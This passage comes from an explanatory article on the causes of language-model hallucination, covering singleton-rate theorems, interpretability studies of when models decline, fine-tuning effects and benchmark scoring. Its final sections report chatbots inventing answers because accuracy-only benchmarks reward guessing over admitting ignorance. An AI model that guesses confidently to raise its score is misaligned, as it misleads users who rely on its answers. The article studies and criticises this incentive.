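- 14 million repeat facts that the data already covered better.

There are now 20 − 4 + 7 = 23 million singletons out of 125 million statements, so the rate has fallen to 18.4%. The next table applies the correction terms, assuming that every fact is a date with 364 wrong alternatives and that the model is perfectly calibrated.

| | Before the update | After the update |
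|---|---|---|
| Statements | 100 million | 125 million |
| Singletons | 20 million | 23 million |
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Correction for the number of wrong answers | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Correction for chance | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | 18.0% | 16.5% |
| Maximum error rate for the memorizing model | 20.1% | 18.5% |

The corrections are about 2 points, which is small compared with the singleton rate, so most of the predicted errors remain. But they are larger than the 1.6-point improvement, so the theorem can't guarantee that every calibrated model would improve. The improvement is more certain for the memorizing model, because its error rate depends directly on the share of missing facts. At this scale, the singleton rate estimates that share to within about 0.1 points, with 99% confidence.

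Other updates of the same size could have very different effects:

| Update of 25 million statements | Repeat an old singleton | State a new fact once | Repeat better-covered facts | New singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 million | 7 million | 14 million | 18.4% |
| More coverage of obscure people already in the data | 12 million | 2 million | 11 million | 8.0% |
| More text about famous people | 0 | 0 | 25 million | 16.0% |
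| Local obituaries of people new to the data | 1 million | 18 million | 6 million | 29.6% |

The rate rises if the number of new singletons in the update, minus the number of old ones it repeats, is more than 20% of the added statements, which is 5 million in this case. In the first example, the difference was only 3 million.

The update about famous people lowers the singleton rate to 16% without adding any facts, because the rate is a share of statements. The theorem assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those statements, so a larger share of data about famous people implies a larger share of questions about them. Someone who asks about an obscure person gains nothing from this update. The obituaries raise the rate but give the model 18 million facts it could not have learned before. Anyone comparing the two updates should therefore ask both models the same questions.

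Real updates also fit poorly with the assumption that all the data comes from one unchanging source. If the 25 million statements in the first example came from the same source as the original data, Good–Turing estimation would predict that at most about 5 million of them state facts missing from the first 100 million. The example has 7 million, which could happen if the new text covered people who had only recently become prominent. The 18.4% then applies to questions about the combined mix of old and new subjects, not to the original mix.

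Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, a constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once as the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall, though perhaps very slowly, because it divides the number of singletons by all statements, including repetitions. Suppose the number of distinct facts grows in proportion to the number of statements raised to the power of 0.9, and a fixed share of those facts are singletons. Four times as much data would reduce a singleton rate of 20% only to 17.4%, while the number of singletons would grow to about three and a half times its original size.

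### Do the premises hold?

Kalai and colleagues assume that training examples are conversations with the same mix of questions that users ask, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails, but the rates could also be lower. Their examples of likely singletons include facts from obituaries and notes of town meetings, which most users never ask about. If only 5% of users' questions concerned facts missing from the data, a model that had memorized the answers to the rest would get about 5% wrong, even with a singleton rate of 20%.

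The theorem assumes that facts follow no pattern, which is truer of birthdays than of many other facts. A person's name can hint at their nationality, and a football club's league narrows down who might coach it. A model that uses such clues will guess right more often than the theorem allows for. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of possible answers falls. With ten wrong alternatives, the 2/*W* correction is 20 percentage points, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. The theorem is therefore of little use for a question such as which Bolivian city is the fifth largest, where only a few names are plausible.

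Other theorists consider what a model can infer about facts it has not seen. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) treats hallucination as a failure to generalize from training examples to new cases. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that nobody can claim one way of learning is better than another without making assumptions about the new cases. *No Free Lunch* (2024) looks for the weakest assumptions about the facts under which a model could learn without hallucinating. No general theorem about language models can therefore establish whether a birthday and a chemical formula are equally hard to infer, because the answer depends on the subject matter.

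The remaining premise is that the model is calibrated, which pretraining encourages. Suppose a model gives too little total probability to the statements it accepts. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, then rescaling everything to add up to 100%, would reduce the penalty that pretraining minimizes. Training should therefore bring *δ* close to zero, if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. The pretraining result supports the premise only indirectly, because multiple-choice answers aren't the same as free-form statements.

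A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated, as a program that only repeats its training data does. In the example of the 1,000 birthdays, the program would give all its probability to the 800 people whose birthdays are in that data, although they make up only 80% of the source. *δ* is then 20 points, so the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. The program makes no errors, but it also never states a birthday that is missing from its training data.

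Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration while still producing new statements. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and very few are, most new statements will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. If one in every 365 candidate statements is true, a model with a 20% innovation rate should hallucinate about 19.9% of the time on average.

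Without an extra assumption about unseen facts, one of the bounds in Kalai and Vempala's 2023 paper weakens as the training data grows, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava prove bounds that don't weaken this way and conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. More data can still reduce how often a calibrated model has to innovate, because less of the source is missing. Das and Srivastava also count any statement that the source could never produce as a hallucination, even if it is true. By their definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it states a true fact that Wikipedia lacks.

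### A model that abstains

Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates, made of a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the response "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. Avoiding hallucination by abstaining is consistent with the lower bound, because a system that abstains in this way is not calibrated as a predictor of the source text.

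Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text wouldn't be enough to make a model abstain reliably. The singleton theorem already covers data that contains such replies, and a calibrated model learns to give them about as often as the text does. But people who write obituaries know the date of death, so they seldom write that they don't know it. From their text, the model learns to state dates confidently, even for people whose dates it has never seen. To abstain reliably, it has to respond to gaps in its own knowledge rather than the writer's, which is a task for post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages abstaining.

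A model that had learned to recognize perfectly what it didn't know would decline about 20% of questions before the data update and about 18.4% afterwards, and would make no errors in either case. Newer data would let it answer more questions, but its error rate would depend on how well it recognized the ones it couldn't answer.

Research on "language generation in the limit" studies a related trade-off between avoiding errors and producing varied output. The learner sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language (here, any set of strings) and must produce new ones without being told when it makes a mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can eventually stop making errors. Kalai and colleagues summarize later results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its data must either produce invalid output or fail to cover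 the full range of valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the learner to keep making errors forever but limits how often. A learner allowed a higher error rate can generate more collections of languages, but some remain impossible however high the permitted rate. These theories give the learner unlimited time and examples, so the results don't predict error rates for a chatbot.

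### Is hallucination mathematically inevitable?

A separate argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the broad definition that Cossio reports, which allows only one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

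Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every model in some large class, such as all those that finish their calculations within a certain time limit, and include each model at every stage of training. They then construct a set of correct answers that contradicts each entry on the list at least once. Here is a small version with three models and invented answers:

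| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Model B | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model C | 5 | 9 | **2** |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Each correct answer is one more than the number in bold above it, so Model A is wrong on question 1, Model B on question 2 and Model C on question 3. The full list continues forever. If each correct answer is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. A model retrained on newer data is another row in the table, so the argument applies to it too.

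The construction defines the correct answers to contradict the models' answers, but nothing suggests that birthdays or capital cities depend on what language models answer. Xu and colleagues reply that the limits of their formal world also apply to the real world, because the formal world is part of it. That argument shows that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly, but it doesn't show that the failures include any question people ask. The theorem is compatible with OpenAI's claim that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, because the theorem's definition of hallucination usually includes answering "I don't know".

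Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, in which the same set of correct answers makes every model fail. They object that infinitely many failures can still be extremely rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after the 20th wrong fails on infinitely many questions but answers wrongly about once in a million times.

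Suzuki and colleagues then prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, given suitable algorithms, enough good training data, and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the computability theorem. This answers Xu and colleagues convincingly, but Kalai and Vempala less well. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's result as concerning a difference between the real world and the training data, but Kalai and Vempala draw their training data from the same source that the model has to match, and the errors arise because any sample of it is finite.

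The two results are compatible, because the share of missing facts approaches zero as the sample grows without limit, but they have different implications for an actual update, which adds a limited amount of text. If the singleton rate fell as slowly as in the earlier example, reducing it from 20% to 2% would take ten billion times as much data, or 10¹⁸ statements instead of 100 million. If the number of distinct facts instead grew with the square root of the number of statements, a hundred times as much data would be enough.

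## Why a fact in the training data can still come out wrong

Chatbots also get many facts wrong that are in their training data, and the singleton rate doesn't cover these errors. Researchers have traced them to false recognition, competition between similar facts, and the way the data states a fact. Adding text can help with some of these problems, but fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it had already learned.

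### Recognizing a name without recalling the fact

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that whether a chatbot declines to answer when it can't recall a fact depends partly on whether it recognizes the name in the question. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. The labels are rough, because a model can guess correctly or fail to recall the particular facts they chose.

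They then looked for this distinction in the model's activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given text. Each position in the list is called a feature, and many features are active only for one recognizable topic.

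The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. One was active on unknown names of all four types, including the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Another was active on real names such as LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training cutoffs, as one would expect if they track familiarity.

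These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strongly amplified the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma 2 chatbot, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature made the chatbot invent an answer about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

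The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Attention heads are parts of the model that copy information from one position in the text to another, and some carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. Amplifying the feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the name was familiar. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar may therefore fail to use facts it has learned.

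*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces the opposite mistake in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. The researchers built a "replacement model" that approximates Haiku's calculations with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how strongly the active features influenced each other and the reply. They tested the graph by suppressing or amplifying groups of features in Haiku itself.

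Their graphs suggest that Haiku declines to answer by default, because any prompt in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the output is "Basketball". When the question is about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the group, and the output is an apology instead of an answer.

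The default failed when someone asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression Haiku declined. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku declined without any intervention.

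Karpathy's papers are widely cited, so their titles were almost certainly in Haiku's training data. The graph explains why Haiku answered instead of declining, and once it had started to answer, a well-known paper from Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess. But the graph doesn't explain why Haiku failed to retrieve one of the correct titles.

Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not that they are common. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew the published cases from those successes. The replacement model is also imperfect and doesn't explain how the attention heads choose what to copy. Some interventions gave unexpected results. For example, amplifying the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Most of the effects required very strong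 interventions. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence from ten models with three to 14 billion parameters. The questions included some with no definite answer and others whose supporting text lacked the necessary information. Just before each reply began, they took the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first token of a refusal. A positive result means the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched whether the model then answered or refused about 98% of the time.

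The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The difference in scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did have relevant information. But the AUROC describes the questions as a group and does not show that a model detected the problem in each of the 27%.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and declining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. The components that push the model towards answering act in earlier layers, and those that push it towards declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the later components did little, even when the researchers multiplied their output by 1,000. A small classifier that used the activations of both kinds of component improved the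 decision by 12.2 percentage points.

Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the type of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests models with questions about invented things, such as which constellation contains the star "Bolo-03459". For some relations, a simple formula converts a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. Models tend to invent answers about these relations and to decline questions about relations that the formula fits poorly. One explanation is that the formula gives a plausible output for any name, even one the model has never encountered.

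Together, these results suggest that a data update could create new errors. Suppose an update adds dozens of news stories that mention a scientist, but none gives her birthplace. Her name may become familiar enough to suppress a refusal, so a model that used to decline to give her birthplace might now invent one. None of these studies compared a model before and after an update, so how often this happens is unknown.

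### Common facts that override rarer ones

Sometimes a model ignores the part of a question that makes the answer unusual. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model gave the name it most often associates with the country because "North Korea" overshadowed "singer". Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 attributed the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Jared Kaplan instead of Yi Tay. Kaplan wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

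Zhang and colleagues tried to predict how often this happens. They trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens, so that they controlled every "fact" in the data and none was false. The sentences came in pairs of types that shared most of their wording but had different endings, one common and one rare. The researchers measured a relative hallucination rate, *R*:

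*R* = (how often the model gives the common ending to the rare prompt) ÷ (how often it gives the common ending to the common prompt)

If a model completes 90% of the common prompts correctly but also gives the common ending to 45% of the rare ones, *R* is 50%. The proposed law relates *R* to three variables:

- *P*, or relative popularity, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
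- *L*, or relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinctive, so *L* is 7 ÷ 1 = 7.
- *S* is the size of the model.

When two of the variables stay fixed, *R* rises with the logarithm of the third. For popularity, the law is:

*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*₀)

Here *α* and *P*₀ are constants estimated from the experiments. The laws for *L* and *S* have the same form with their own constants. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*. If *R* were 20% at *P* = 5 and 30% at *P* = 10, it would be 40% at *P* = 20.

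The researchers used the constants from these artificial sentences to predict error rates in other models that they trained further on ordinary-language tasks. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the measured rate, so for a measured rate of 50%, a typical prediction would be about four percentage points too high or too low. The fit is good, but the formula can't hold for every value of *P*, because it gives a negative rate when *P* is below *P*₀ and a rate above 100% when *P* is large enough. No one can yet calculate *P* accurately for real training data, which can state the same fact in many different ways.

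If the law holds for real text, the balance of an update matters more than its size. Suppose the training data has 100 statements of a common fact and 10 of a similar but rarer one, so *P* is 10. An update that doubles both counts leaves *P* at 10, and the law predicts no improvement. An update that adds 300 statements of the common fact and 10 of the rarer one raises *P* to 20, which makes the error more likely.

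*R* also rises with model size. Zhang and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at compressing their data into general patterns, which override the exceptions. *R* counts only one kind of substitution between competing facts, so its rise doesn't mean that larger models make more errors overall.

The rarer fact is often still available in the model. To recover it, Zhang and colleagues run the model on the question twice, once with the overshadowed word hidden, and favour answers that the word makes more probable. Suppose someone asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives these probabilities, which are invented for the illustration:

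| Answer | Full question | "African" hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| An African researcher | 10% | 2% | 5 |

The model would normally name Bengio, as one of the Qwen chatbots did when asked this question. Ranking the answers by their ratio puts the African researcher first. Without further training, this method raised a Llama 2 chatbot's accuracy from 8.5% to 26.8% on a test that required it to use a supplied passage that contradicted its training. Most answers were still wrong, so hidden knowledge of this kind can be only partly recovered.

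### Falsehoods that the data repeats

Zhang and colleagues trained their models only on true statements, but real training data also contains common misconceptions. If many web pages say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and few correct them, pretraining will favour the false claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer incorrectly because of a misconception. The best model they tested in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, which the researchers attributed to larger models imitating human text more closely.

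The comparison was somewhat unfair to large models. While writing the questions, Lin and colleagues discarded many that the largest version of GPT-3 answered correctly, so the remaining questions partly reflect that model's weaknesses. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after post-training. Newer training text can help if it contains more corrections, but it may not, because people keep repeating old misconceptions.

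### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also learn from a true statement how to answer one question but not its reverse, which Berglund and colleagues called the "reversal curse" in 2023. When asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time, but it named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

Pretraining on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but it gives little direct training in producing his name after hers. Many more web pages start with Cruise than with his mother. To rule out other explanations, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts stated in only one order, and the models' accuracy in the opposite order was close to zero. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the difficulty is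 in retrieving the fact from the weights.

Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem in 2024 by also training models on reversed copies of their text. Reasoning before answering may help models retrieve facts more generally. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models failed to state facts they had learned, but sometimes could after reasoning. A data update that states a new fact in only one order may therefore correct the answers to some questions about it and leave others wrong.

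### Adding new facts by fine-tuning

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so a developer might try to update it by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a small dataset. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning new facts this way harms a model's use of old ones. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions and answers derived from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" They counted any wrong answer to a closed-book test question as a sign of hallucination, whether or not the model sounded confident.

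First, they had to find out which facts the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, then sorted the facts into four groups:

- **Highly known:** the temperature-0 answers were always right.
- **Maybe known:** the temperature-0 answers were sometimes right.
- **Weakly known:** only answers at the higher temperature were ever right.
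- **Unknown:** all 170 answers were wrong.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large datasets with different mixtures of these groups. The models took much longer to learn unknown facts. Performance on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the models had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Performance then fell as they learned the rest. The table compares models at that peak with models trained for 50 passes. All the test questions concern facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

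| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, at the peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

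After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model got 44% of the highly known facts wrong, although it had answered them reliably before fine-tuning. Across all the mixtures, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the dataset that consisted of newly learned facts. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question missing from the fine-tuning data.

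Stopping early avoided most of the damage, as did removing the unknown facts. The researchers also tried keeping the unknown questions but replacing their answers with "I don't know". With a dataset that was half unknown, this changed the results at the peak as follows, calculated from the published figures:

| Answers to unknown examples | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
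| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The replacement removed well over half of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of correct answers by nearly seven percentage points. After 50 passes, the rate of wrong answers was still about 21%, compared with 61% for the model trained on the true answers. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta applied a similar principle to Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

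### Does fine-tuning teach guessing or overwrite facts?

Gekhman and colleagues favoured a behavioural explanation. If a model has to give answers it hasn't learned, it may acquire a general habit of answering without knowledge. They tested only one model, so it was unclear whether others would behave the same way.

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the basic result in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They use "hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. When they trained the smallest Qwen model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy was stable when they left out the unknown facts.

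They offer a different explanation, which is that new facts interfere with old facts about similar names. They tested this by teaching models the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena", while others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, but the codes lowered it by four at most. The researchers also made two intermediate sets by replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of code, and trained models on 10,000 facts of each kind:

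| Invented places | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the cosine between the model's internal representations, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified mathematical model of memory, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer about Milan:

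change in score ≈ learning rate × effect on the answer "Greece" × similarity of "Bergadena" and "Milan"

If enough of these changes accumulate, "Greece" becomes more probable than "Italy" and the model gives the wrong country for Milan. This is less likely for a fact that the model had learned strongly, because the correct answer started with a larger lead.

A general habit of guessing doesn't easily explain the results, because the models learned just as many unknown answers for the codes as for the realistic names. That explanation is still possible, though, because a model could learn to guess about code-like strings without changing how it handles ordinary names. The "I don't know" experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it removes both the training in guessing and the new facts that could interfere with old ones.

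*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related effect found in other research. After models learned new facts, the answers they had learned became more probable even in unrelated contexts. This looks like interference, but it spreads further than similarity between names would suggest.

Kaplan and colleagues also show that most of this forgetting can be avoided. Their method, called self-distillation, briefly trains the model on known facts and saves a copy, then adds a penalty whenever further training moves the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. The model learned nearly all the new facts, and its score on the old ones fell by about two points instead of 15. Gekhman and colleagues' results therefore show a risk of ordinary fine-tuning rather than an inevitable result of learning new facts. Kaplan and colleagues think that fine-tuning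 may sometimes damage a model's ability to recall a fact without erasing it.

Neither study tested pretraining a new model on newer data. The fine-tuning in these experiments repeated a small set of questions many times, with no other text to reinforce the model's earlier knowledge. A model pretrained from scratch learns old and new facts from the same large mixture. If learning one fact makes the model less accurate on another, a later passage about the other fact can correct the error. Similar names could still interfere with each other, but there is no reason to expect the 15-point loss that Kaplan and colleagues found.

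Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on a large amount of additional text, falls between these two methods. It changes which facts the model recalls and can also make the model less likely to decline to answer, as apparently happened with PLLuM 24B.

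## Why models guess when they do not know

Chatbots still don't reliably say "I don't know" when they lack a fact. If post-training could teach them to, gaps in their training data would leave questions unanswered without adding errors. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong: ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to the tests that developers use to compare models, because most of these tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

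### How ordinary scoring rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so a model that guessed 3,650 birthdays it did not know would earn about 10 points and make about 3,640 errors. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank it above a model that abstained every time and made no errors.

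Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They assume that every question has an answer the grader would accept and that the number of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them must have some chance of being right. The proof also covers models that can search the web, since a search may not find the answer. Newer training data reduces the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but guessing on the remaining questions raises its expected score as much as before.

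The incentive to guess is stronger for some questions than for others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that random guessing always beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test. On open questions, a guess helps only if the model has some relevant information. A blind guess at the title of an obscure dissertation would almost never be right, so accuracy scoring gives a model little reason to make one, although a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining.

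### Setting a penalty for errors

Some human exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants answers only when the chance of being right exceeds some threshold *t* can set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

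*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 50% chance of being right can then expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point if it answers, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version published in 2026.) The table shows the expected score for answering at the four thresholds that Kalai and colleagues use:

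| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 50% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75, and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

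Penalties of this kind are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state how it will be scored, which they call an "open rubric". The right threshold varies, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If a test hides its penalty, a model that guesses often will do best when the penalty is low and one that abstains often will do best when it is high, and neither is better in general. A single model can do well at every threshold if the question states the penalty and the model adjusts how often it abstains.

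They want such instructions added to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the main tests reward guessing. They acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold. A model could therefore adjust well to stated penalties in a test and still guess too often in ordinary conversation.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common accuracy scoring is. Nine marked each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a multiple-choice science test; SWE-bench, a test of software repair; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

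The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. Even on this benchmark, a reply of "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer.

The review covered only a few influential tests. HELM, the larger collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains some tests that accept "I don't know". One of them, on social bias, includes many questions for which that is the correct answer.

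Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly and gave its confidence as 0% would have no calibration error.

Scoring practices have begun to change. The 2026 version of the paper mentions a "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error, so guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

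### Two models with similar knowledge

Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can hide. Kalai and colleagues first compared OpenAI's published figures for o4-mini and a newer small model, GPT-5-thinking-mini. They later tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini themselves, both with the questions alone and with an added instruction to make a best guess:

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
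|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Later test, question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Later test, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the GPT-5 model but makes nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would put the GPT-5 model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below zero, worse than a program that always abstained.

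The instruction to guess removed o4-mini's lead over GPT-5-mini, which had scored lower because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100, getting about 6 right and 56 wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the added answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. It was therefore fairly good at choosing which questions to decline, although it still answered many that it should have declined.

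GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7% with no change to its weights or training data. Anyone comparing error rates before and after a data update therefore needs to know whether one model guesses more readily than the other.

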